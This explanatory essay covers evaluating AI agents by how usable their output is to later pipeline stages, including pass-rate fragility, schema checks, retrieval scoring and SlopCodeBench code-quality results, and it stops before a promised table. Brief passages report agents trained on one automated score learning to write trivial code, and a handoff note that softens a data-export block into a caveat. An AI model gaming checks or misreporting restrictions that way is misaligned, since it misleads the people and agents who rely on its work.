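# Judging the Output of AI Agents by How Usable It Is to the Next Stage

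## Pipelines, handoffs and the limits of a stage's own check

A pipeline is a sequence of stages in which AI agents or people each work from what earlier stages produced. Software development, research reports and customer service can all take this form. Evaluators usually score a stage by testing whether it finished its own part. That test doesn't measure how well the next agent or person can work from the result, or how much effort that takes. Agents can differ enough in these respects to change which one a team should use.

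A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text in reply to text. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, calls this software the harness. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action.

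Suppose an online shop wants to charge customers in euros as well as dollars. One agent writes a plan that lists the files to change and the behaviour the shop wants. Another agent writes code from the plan. A reviewer, who may be an agent or a person, reads the code and approves it or sends it back. Six months later, a developer who had no part in this work has to add a third currency, starting from the existing code.

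A handoff is any transfer of an output, finished or not, from one stage to the next. The producer is the agent or person who hands the output on, and the recipient is the one who must work from it. The coding agent is the recipient of the plan and the producer of the code. A common arrangement has a planner, an implementer and a reviewer, which *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) traces to software frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT. According to Xu and colleagues, a requirements document in MetaGPT guides the design of the architecture and interfaces, and then the implementation and testing. The developer who adds the third currency months after the review is also a recipient, just as the reviewer is.

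Code usually reaches its reviewer as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase that others can discuss and then merge or refuse. GitHub, a site that hosts code, lets a project require passing checks and approvals before anyone merges a change (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, 2026). Most often the check is a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two kinds of test in a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Some tests fail before the change and should pass after it, to show that it solves the problem, while others pass before and should still pass, to show that it broke nothing else.

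A local check tests a stage's output on its own. Examples include running a test suite and checking that a plan has all its required headings. Some pipelines consist almost entirely of local checks. *TAG* (2026) proposes a design in which every stage has its own tests, an output leaves the pipeline at the first stage where it fails, and only outputs that pass every stage's tests go into production.

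### Defining downstream usability

Downstream usability is how well, and at what cost, a recipient can do the next task from an output. Put as a quantity, it is the result to expect when a particular recipient gets a particular output, less the effort that recipient spends:

$U(o) = E[V \mid o, r] - E[C \mid o, r]$

Here $o$ is the output, $r$ the recipient, $V$ the value of what the recipient ends up with, and $C$ the recipient's effort, whether hours of work or the price of computing, expressed in the same units as $V$. The definition needs an expectation because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and because nobody knows in advance what change will follow the euro code. The next task takes some effort however good the output is. The handoff cost is the additional effort that arises because the output is unclear, incomplete or wrong. Evaluations often leave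 effort out. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* notes that work on multi-agent frameworks mostly reports quality, with cost and delay as secondary figures if at all.

A comparison of producers has to use the same recipient throughout. A skilled developer can succeed with a bad plan and a weak agent can fail with a good one, so a team that changes the producer and recipient together cannot tell which change made the difference. *Evaluating NLG systems* (van Miltenburg, 2023), a short guide to testing software that writes text, describes an experiment of this kind, in which a team replaces one module, leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged, and checks whether the final output improves. Because a usability score depends on the recipient as well as the output, a score from one recipient may not hold for another.

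### Three outputs that all pass

Low usability can hide behind a passing check in at least three ways.

The output may be wrong in a way that the check does not cover. One SWE-bench task concerns how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The password goes into a setting that accepts only text, so correct code converts it to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 proposed fixes that passed without the conversion. They strengthened the benchmark's tests and re-ran 11,041 previously passing fixes from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). Language models wrote those tests, so some of the rejections may be mistaken, although Yu and colleagues loosened tests that depended too closely on one reference solution.

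The output may also be correct but hard to build on. Suppose the euro code always charges the right amount and passes every test, but the agent pasted the conversion formula into eleven files. The developer who adds the third currency must find all eleven copies, and will probably miss one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, notes that a program can pass every test and still be hard to read, slow or open to attack. METR found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing pull requests they reviewed from 2024 and 2025 agents, because of faults like these as well as plain errors.

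An output can also be accurate and well made but lack something the recipient needs and cannot get elsewhere. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests this case experimentally. One agent identifies a restriction, such as an unresolved block on exporting customer data, and passes this to an executing agent in a handoff note. The executor sees the note but not the full policy. Its instructions are to fall back to a safe action if the note states an explicit block, and to proceed if the note states only a caveat. A note that softens the block into a caveat can therefore read well and still lead the executor to proceed.

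Better tests would catch the Django error but not the eleven copies, because the code behaves correctly. A test of the note's format would also miss the softened restriction.

### When the local score picks the wrong producer

Suppose two producers, A and B, each attempt the same 100 tasks. Outputs that fail the local check go no further, and one recipient works from all the rest.

| | Producer A | Producer B |
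|---|---|---|
| Outputs that pass the local check | 95 | 85 |
| Recipient's success rate on those | 60% | 90% |
| Tasks that succeed end to end | 57 | 76.5 |
| Outputs that pass, then fail with the recipient | 38 | 8.5 |

A leads by ten points on the local check, but it succeeds on only 57% of tasks end to end (0.95 × 0.60), compared with 76.5% for B (0.85 × 0.90). A team that chose by the local score would therefore choose the worse producer. Because the two rates are multiplied, the producer with the larger lead as a ratio does better overall. A's pass rate is 1.12 times B's, but the recipient succeeds on B's passing outputs 1.5 times as often as on A's. To match B, A would need the recipient to succeed on about 80.5% of its passing outputs.

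The comparison is worse for A when the recipient's effort is counted. The check catches B's 15 failures before the recipient has done any work, and B could try again. The recipient discovers A's 38 failures only after trying to work from them.

The tasks on which B failed the check may have been the hard ones. If so, the recipient reached 90% partly because it received easier work. The end-to-end figures avoid this problem because both producers started from the same 100 tasks.

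Real rankings can be about as fragile. Under the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues wrote, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and its rank from first to fifth. This compares a weak check with a stricter one and involves no recipient, but it shows how little a narrow lead on a check may mean. Leads have since narrowed. By September 1, 2026, the best system on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%, according to Kadam. Once the leading producers all pass nearly everything, almost any important difference between them must show up after the check.

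### Why the scores come apart

A check covers only some properties of an output. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, lists nine characteristics, and functional tests mainly address one of them. The tests in SWE-bench are narrower still. Developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix, which Yu and colleagues point out is different from separating every correct fix from every incorrect one. Outside software, Xu and colleagues cite a customer-service benchmark that counts a run as a "false pass" if the agent reaches the right final state but skips a required disclosure or never obtains consent. In Kadam's tests of thirteen current models, the more capable models wrote code that was more secure and more maintainable (easier for others to correct, adapt and extend), but not more efficient. Even so, on one set of repository-level tasks, the leading agents wrote code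 that worked but was insecure about four times in ten.

The burden also falls on someone else, which economists call an externality. Baltes and colleagues apply the term to AI-written contributions, which take little effort to generate but a good deal of expert time to review. One team in their material had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. A producer that took longer to explain its changes, or to merge eleven copies of a formula into one, would do the extra work itself and gain nothing on its local score.

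Selection then widens any gap between passing the tests and being useful to the next stage. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for passing all the tests as a standard recipe for training software agents, and teams also pick agents by pass rate. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest version with a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and is disappointed, because height and skill are only loosely related. A team that keeps whichever of fifty agents has the highest pass rate will be disappointed too, because some of that agent's lead will come from things that help with the tests but not the recipient. Training can widen the gap much further because it changes the agent itself. Kadam found studies in which agents trained on a single automated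 quality score learned to write trivial code, so adding another automatic score to the check may not fix the problem.

### Why teams keep local checks anyway

A stage's own checks are fast, repeatable and need few resources. A test suite can run after every edit, and unless some tests are unstable, it gives the same result each time. A downstream trial needs a recipient, a next task and enough repetitions to average out luck. But even tests can take too many resources. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls running the code the most faithful reward for bug-fixing, yet reports that the resources needed to test whole repositories have led some researchers to use less demanding substitutes, such as similarity to a known fix.

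A local check also stops many bad outputs before a recipient spends time on them. But a correct fix can still fail the check, although Yu and colleagues treat passing as necessary, if insufficient, for correctness. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of just over a quarter of the benchmark, drawn from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. Some of B's 15 failures might therefore have been usable.

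### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers in language processing have argued over this problem since at least the early 1990s, when Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) set out a framework for such tests in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*. Intrinsic evaluation assesses a system's output in its own right, while extrinsic evaluation assesses its effect on something outside the system. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. Checking whether the reports are readable is intrinsic evaluation, and checking whether they help the crew make good decisions is extrinsic. Sparck Jones wrote in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994) that language processing is "only as good as the use made of it". Resnik and Lin (2010) extended the idea by counting the user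 as part of the system, so that evaluation includes the time a person takes as well as the quality of the answer.

Belz's 2009 paper, *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, collected several cases showing that measures of an output's own quality can disagree with how useful it is in practice. Across 15 text-generating systems, eight intrinsic measures agreed strongly with one another, but none had a significant positive correlation with how well people performed the task. Eight parsers, programs that work out the grammar of sentences, ranked differently once researchers put them inside a biomedical search tool. Doctors rated graphs of patient data above written descriptions but diagnosed better from the descriptions. Measuring usability by asking recipients may therefore be misleading, since what they prefer may not be what helps them.

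Extrinsic tests have problems too. *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (2012) objects that they require access to the larger system, that results depend on how someone fitted the component into it, and that applications change so fast that a gain in one may be little evidence of a gain in the next. Belz had already suggested running the demanding extrinsic experiment only once, to find out which easier measure predicts its result, and using that measure from then on. With agents, the selection problem would return as soon as anyone trained on that measure.

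### Technical debt

Software developers call a similar idea technical debt. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building investment management software, Cunningham (1992) observed that immature code may work well and satisfy the customer, but compared shipping it to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, any time later spent on the flawed code is interest. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, quote the definition of technical debt that researchers now use, which is design or implementation choices that are expedient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible. They also argue that the time a developer needs to complete the next change is a useful proxy for maintainability. Measuring that time amounts to measuring the effort term $C$ directly.

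On this view, it is sometimes sensible to write low-usability code, because a script that nobody will open again creates no later work. But Cunningham's small team knew its whole program and kept rewriting the mature parts, so the people who took shortcuts also did the extra work those shortcuts caused, and they could judge when a rewrite was worth the trouble. In a pipeline, the developer with the third currency does the extra work caused by the coding agent's shortcuts.

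## Checking whether a valid output contains what the next stage needs

Many pipelines pass on something other than code, such as a message, a structured record or a set of retrieved documents. These outputs have no test suite. The usual local check tests their format, which shows only that the recipient's software can read them.

### How format validation works

A schema lists the fields that a record must have and the type of value that each may hold. Software agents often exchange records in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. Validation takes four steps:

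1. A parser reads the producer's text and rejects it if it is not legal JSON.
2. A validator confirms that every required field is present.
3. The validator compares each value with its permitted type and with any limits, such as a list of allowed values.
4. The record goes on to the recipient, or the producer gets the error and tries again.

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes a four-stage pipeline that writes test scenarios for tool-using agents, with checks like these between the stages. The pipeline retries an invalid record up to three times and discards it if it is still invalid.

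Other systems enforce the format while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. The software running the model can work out which tokens the schema allows next and set the scores of all others to minus infinity. The model then cannot write a malformed record unless it reaches its length limit before the record is complete.

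Guaranteeing that output fits a schema can stop a model from gathering the information the next stage needs. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six openly downloadable models tasks that required outside information. With tools available and no schema, every model called a tool in every run. With a schema and no tools, the models wrote valid records in 80–100% of runs. With both switched on, no model called a tool. Li and colleagues traced this to the scoring step, where the software ruled out tool calls because the Qwen models begin them with a tag that is not legal JSON. The models still filled in the record, but some left the list of findings empty, and one entered "Simulated Web Search Results" as a company's background. Each condition had only five runs per model, but that is enough to show a fall from 100% to zero when the mechanism is known. Calling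 the tools first and applying the schema in a second request solved the problem but required an extra model call.

### A valid record that is unfit for use

Suppose the online shop has a support agent that hands this record to an agent that pays refunds:

```json
{
  "order_id": "A-1042",
  "refund_usd": 54.00,
  "usd_per_eur": 1.08,
  "rate_date": "2026-03-02",
  "customer_agreed": true,
  "payment_blocks": []
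}
```

The record passes validation because all six fields are present and have the right types, but the exchange rate is three months old. The empty list is incomplete because the support agent never opened the page that shows an unresolved fraud hold on the order. Nothing supports the value `true` because nobody asked the customer, who wanted a replacement.

A stricter check would catch some of this. It could reject any rate more than a day old. It could also require the ID of the message in which the customer agreed and verify that the message exists, though someone would still have to read it to confirm the agreement. The empty list is harder to check because it looks the same whether the agent found no blocks or never searched for them. A `searched_for_blocks` field doesn't help much if the same agent fills it in. A log of the pages the agent opened would be better evidence.

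Wrong values seem to be common even when the output follows the required format. In the scenarios that Karumuri and colleagues generated, the most common fault in a tool call was a wrong value in an otherwise acceptable field. Two judge models from different companies each found this fault four to five times as often as the next most common one.

### Evidence-State Reliability

In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tried to measure the two properties separately. Evidence-State Reliability is the extent to which the evidence reaching a stage is complete, grounded in its sources, consistent and usable enough for that stage's function. A summary good enough for sorting a complaint may therefore lack the detail needed to audit the decision on it.

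The experiment used 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each case had four versions, of which one was clean, one had lost detail through compression, one was missing required items, and one contained noise and contradictions. A single model, GLM-5.2, processed every version in three stages. The decision stage made an assessment or recommendation, the audit stage looked for problems in the evidence and the decision, and the escalation stage tried to recover from them. Seven of the 720 calls produced no usable row because of connection errors.

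Rahman scored each output in two ways. An output was parser-valid if software could read it and find all the required fields. It was a stage success if it also had a positive value in a field indicating whether the result was valid for the stage's purpose.

| Evidence | Valid decisions | Valid audits | Valid escalations | Stage successes among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 of 59 (51%) | 30 of 58 (52%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 85 of 85 |
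| Compressed | 51 of 60 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 0 of 142 |
| Items missing | 35 of 60 (58%) | 41 of 60 (68%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 0 of 108 |
| Conflicting | 46 of 58 (79%) | 52 of 59 (88%) | 37 of 59 (63%) | 0 of 135 |

Damaging the evidence made the outputs more likely to pass the parser's format check. When Rahman compared each damaged case with its clean version, parser validity rose by 7 to 37 percentage points, depending on the stage and the damage, while stage success fell by 41 to 52 points. The rises in validity when items were missing were small enough to be due to chance.

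The audit stage detected the damage in all 141 of its valid outputs on damaged evidence, though six of those outputs were also flagged for false assurance. But none of the 112 valid escalation outputs recovered a successful result. As Rahman points out, a stage can detect that evidence is missing without being able to get it.

The success figures call for some caution because the model itself filled in the field that decides success, and no person checked it. The split of 85 out of 85 against 0 out of 385 is also suspiciously sharp. The field may mostly record whether the model noticed the damage, in which case an output that correctly called the evidence insufficient would count as a failure. The rise in validity is also hard to interpret, because about half of the clean outputs were malformed, which left plenty of room to improve. The experiment is good evidence that a format check can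 miss damaged evidence entirely, but weaker evidence about how much worse the decisions became. It covers one model and one run, and it didn't test stale evidence.

### Scoring a retriever by the answers it makes possible

Success is easier to measure independently when the recipient's task has a known answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever searches a collection for documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Evaluators have traditionally scored retrievers with relevance labels. A person or a model marks which documents are relevant to the question, and the retriever scores well if it ranks those documents near the top.

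Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced the labels with a test of use, which they call eRAG. They give the model the question and one retrieved document, score its answer against the correct one, and repeat this for every document on the list. The score becomes the document's label:

$G_q(d) = E(M(q, \{d\}), y)$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ the document, $M$ the fixed model, $y$ the correct answer and $E$ the scoring rule. An ordinary ranking measure then combines the labels into one score for the retriever.

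Salemi and Zamani tested eRAG by checking how well each kind of label predicted the model's performance when it had all the documents at once. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On a set of real Google queries with 50 documents each, eRAG reached 0.53. Labels for whether a document contained the answer reached 0.35, human relevance labels 0.16, and relevance judgments by another language model 0.03.

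Those results came from T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, in a set-up that reads each document separately before combining them. This suits eRAG, which also scores documents separately. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on six newer models in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* and found the reverse. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of queries, eRAG's rank correlation with answer accuracy was 0.31, against 0.56 for a standard relevance measure. On a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, eRAG's correlation was near zero or negative for all six models.

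Part of the reversal may come from the test itself. Trappolini and colleagues computed the eRAG labels from word overlap, which is a poor measure of correctness. They also counted an answer as correct only if the model had received at least one relevant passage, which favours relevance labels. But they did identify a real weakness in eRAG, which gives the same zero to harmless passages as to those that are on topic but lack the answer and mislead the model. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when one good passage came with four strongly distracting passages than when it came with four weakly distracting ones. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) similarly reports that a model did better with one correct document and four random ones than with the same document and the retriever's top four.

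Trappolini and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps the relevance label and adds a measure of how the model responds to each passage. If a passage contains the answer, its score is the probability that the model attempts an answer from that passage alone. If it doesn't, the score is the negative of that probability. Averaging these scores, with less weight on the negative ones, raised the correlation for the Llama model to 0.67.

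A passage's usefulness also depends on which model receives it. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counted a passage as useful to a model only if the model answered better with it than with no passage, which avoids giving credit for answers the model already knew. Each of four models did best with its own useful passages, next best with passages that people had chosen, and worst with passages useful to a different model. One Llama model answered 36% of the Google queries unaided, 70% with the human choices and 80% with its own set. The 80% is a ceiling, because picking the set required the correct answers. Still, a team that changes its answering model should expect to score its retriever again.

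#### Documents that matter only for the next search

Scoring documents one at a time works less well for agents that search repeatedly. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. That passage alone doesn't answer the question, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search.

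Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted each document an agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from that point. Over 23,322 observations, a document's value in the run had almost no correlation (−0.026) with its value to a reader who saw it alone. About 36% of the documents helped the run and did nothing for the lone reader, but they acknowledge that this share is less impressive given that only 3.3% of documents helped the lone reader at all. Final answers were also slightly better on average after a deletion, so chance variation between runs probably accounts for some of the apparent help. The Lingle case shows that the problem exists, but the size of the problem remains uncertain.

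#### Whether better labels lead to better choices

Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, tested whether scoring documents for evidence that supports an answer, instead of for relevance, would help a team choose a better retriever. Under a standard prompt, the retrievers chosen this way did not lead to better answers on new topics. When the prompt asked the model to cover more of the supported facts, answers improved by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The retrievers and the model were the same both times, so the value of the score depended on the model's instructions.

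The researchers also filtered the documents directly. Human annotators confirmed that the filter tended to keep the better evidence. The answers' scores improved under one judge model but did not change under another. With only 18 topics, small effects would be easy to miss. Even so, a downstream score can't be more reliable than the method used to grade the final answer.

### What per-stage pass rates hide

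Teams often report a pass rate for each stage and multiply the rates to estimate how the whole pipeline will do. If stage $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and the stages fail independently, then

$P(\text{all succeed}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$

If ten stages each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, all ten succeed about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the same formula to show that a 99% success rate per step falls to 90.4% over ten steps and 36.6% over a hundred.

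The calculation is useful as a warning but forecasts poorly, because it assumes that stages fail independently. Without that assumption, ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time can all succeed together in anywhere from 50% to 95% of cases. The rate is 50% if every failure hits a different case, because the ten 5% failure rates add up, and 95% if all ten stages fail on the same hard cases.

For Rahman's clean cases, multiplying the three validity rates (51%, 52% and 42%) predicts that 11% would get through all three stages. The actual figure was 17 of 60, or 28%, because failures fell on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

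*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, gives the same account, in which shared hard cases push the true figure above the product, while scattered failures and faults that arise at handoffs push it below. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) suggests that clustering can also lower the figure, when one wrong assumption ruins everything after it. That seems mistaken for this measure, because a run fails with its first error and later errors don't change the result.

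The product of the stages' success rates is exact if each rate covers only the cases that every earlier stage got right. Few teams will have those rates, since measuring them requires running the stages together. Separate tests can miss a fault in the connection between stages. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), Gemini Flash 3 completed a data analysis in 100% of runs when it wrote one script for the whole job, but in none when it wrote a separate script for each step, because it mishandled a file path at the second step every time.

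Later stages can also repair earlier mistakes, which the product ignores. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) considers both the wrong answers that a later step puts right and the right answers that it spoils. If a proportion $a$ of answers arrives correct, and the step corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones and corrupts a share $d$ of the right ones, the proportion correct afterwards is

$a' = a(1 - d) + (1 - a)c$

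A reviewer that corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones would raise one pipeline's accuracy from 60% to 77%, but lower another's from 95% to about 93%. The reviewer's rates of correcting and spoiling answers may also not carry over to another pipeline, because some wrong answers are nearly correct and easier to repair than others.

### What boundary checks catch and what only use reveals

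A check between stages can catch any fault that someone anticipated and that a program can detect from the record and its sources. These faults include missing fields, expired dates, totals that don't add up and citations of documents that don't exist.

They don't help when nobody knew that the recipient would need a particular detail. To find that out, someone has to have the recipient try the task with and without the detail. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) does this for pipelines of language models, which lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy at handoffs. It gives the original problem text back to one stage at a time and measures how much accuracy returns. Long filler text that shared almost no words with the problem recovered no accuracy. Recovery also stayed flat until more than half of the real text was restored, and three quarters of the text recovered only 15–40% of the loss.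 A check that measured how much of the source a message preserved would have rated a half-complete message well above an empty one, though the recipient did about as badly with either.

Teams can run a similar trial on search agents. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), evaluators still judge these agents mainly by their final answers, but the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark keeps the document collection the same so that a team can compare retrievers and agents separately. A team can run trials like these on a sample of handoffs, find out which details recipients were missing, and add them to the schema.

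## Measuring code structure as a sign of future maintenance cost

A trial with a recipient is harder to arrange for code, because the developer who has to change it may not arrive for months. Static measures estimate the cost of that change in advance. A program computes them from the text of the code, without running it. They are based on the idea that some features, such as long functions with many branches, make code harder to understand. Developers spend about 60% of their time understanding code, according to research cited in *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022).

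### Complexity, duplication and composite scores

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. If the shop's payment function has an `if` to choose between dollars and euros and a loop to retry failed payments, it scores 3. Cognitive complexity is a newer variant that adds a penalty for nesting, because someone reading an `if` inside a loop inside another `if` has to keep all three conditions in mind.

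Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines in the codebase. Tools ignore short repeats, which are often harmless. SonarQube, which He, Miller and colleagues used in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), usually counts a repeated block only if it contains at least ten consecutive statements or 100 tokens. If the currency formula the agent pasted into eleven files is one line long, SonarQube will miss all eleven copies.

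Composite scores combine several such signs into one number. CodeHealth, a commercial score from CodeScene, is based on "code smells", patterns that developers associate with trouble, such as deeply nested logic or a function that takes too many inputs. According to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026), the software checks for 25 smells in Python and scores each file from 1 to 10 by their number and severity. A file is healthy at 9 or above and on alert below 4. These boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. CodeScene's staff set them using examples they had scored by hand, and in 2022 a file needed only 8 to count as healthy.

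### How SlopCodeBench works

Most coding benchmarks score an agent once, on a codebase that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to build on its own design. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation. The agent therefore receives its own work and can find out what it decided before only by reading the code.

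One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then structure-based search, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have a lot to rewrite to support the other languages, while one that gives every language the same interface can add a language without changing the rest of the code.

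The specifications cover only what a user would see, such as commands and their output. They don't prescribe functions or files, and the agents never see the tests. Orlanski and colleagues wanted to observe how the agents decided to organise the program, and prescribed functions or files, or visible tests, would have given them hints.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline in the code. Structural erosion is the extent to which complexity collects in functions that are already complex. Each function $f$ has a mass:

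$m(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$

Here $CC$ is cyclomatic complexity and $SLOC$ is the number of lines of source code. The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

$\text{Erosion} = \dfrac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} m(f)}{\sum_{f} m(f)}$

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

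$\text{Verbosity} = \dfrac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{cloned lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$

A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. A line that is both flagged and cloned counts once. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

Suppose the shop's payment code has three functions, with complexities of 20, 5 and 4 and lengths of 100, 16 and 25 lines. Their masses are 20 × 10 = 200, 5 × 4 = 20 and 4 × 5 = 20. Only the first function is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/240, or 0.83.

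Now suppose an agent splits the largest function into four, each with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines. Each has a mass of 30 and none is above the threshold, so erosion falls to 0 regardless of where the agent made the cuts. But whether a third currency is now easier to add does depend on where they are. If one of the four functions does all the currency conversion, the developer only has to change that one. If the agent cut the old function every 25 lines and passed a dozen variables from each piece to the next, the developer still has to read everything, and now has to jump between functions to do it.

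An agent can also lower the score without touching the large function. Ten pointless 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 1, add 40 to the total mass and lower erosion from 0.83 to 0.71, but they make the codebase 160 lines longer and no easier to work with.

### How the agents' code changed

SlopCodeBench has three pass rates. The strict rate counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and the earlier ones. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests, and the core rate covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows. In the table below, the results for GPT 5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 come from the leaderboard on the *SlopCode Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a company that helped pay for the benchmark. The other results come from Orlanski and colleagues, who tested 15 models. Effort is a setting for how much reasoning a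 model does.

| Model and effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, high | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | $0.34 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | $3.17 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.4, high | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | $0.72 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
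| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | $1.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | $4.17 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

None of the 15 models solved any problem from the first checkpoint to the last. GPT 5.5 had the best strict rate, 14.8%. The strict rate is harsh because one mistake at the second checkpoint can cause every later checkpoint to fail. Judging by the core rates, the better agents usually got the main behaviour right. Newer models have raised the best strict rate only to 16.3%, three more checkpoints out of 196.

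Structural erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines with a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which made its mass about 18 times as large. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same two branches for each of seven options instead of using one helper function.

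The average cost of a checkpoint also rose, to 2.2 times its starting level by the end of a problem. Some of this increase probably came from the agent having a larger program to read, which would happen even if the code's quality didn't decline. Isolating the effect of declining quality would require a comparison in which agents start the later checkpoints from well-organised code.

#### Comparison with human projects

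Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 saved versions from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

The gap in average erosion is large and doesn't seem to depend on which human projects one picks. Hobby projects with under 100 GitHub stars (a rough sign of popularity) averaged 0.33, and major projects with over 10,000 averaged 0.37.

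The difference in speed is harder to interpret because the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step is a checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled versions, which could contain almost any amount of work. Verbosity also rose in 68% of the human projects with enough history, not far below the agents' 75.5%. The verbosity comparison is somewhat biased against agents, because the researchers chose many of the 137 patterns to catch habits that they and others had noticed in agents' code.

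The gap has since narrowed. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 0.16, below the human average, but its erosion was still 0.56. Erosion also depends on the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at extra high, but its strict pass rate was slightly lower and each checkpoint cost about four times as much.

### Prompting for cleaner code

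If agents write poorly structured code because nobody asks for anything better, a different prompt might fix the problem. The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench asks only for a program that satisfies the specification. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives on three models. One told the agent to plan before writing. The other, called anti-slop, told it to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` statements and single-use variables. The table gives the results of switching from the standard prompt to anti-slop.

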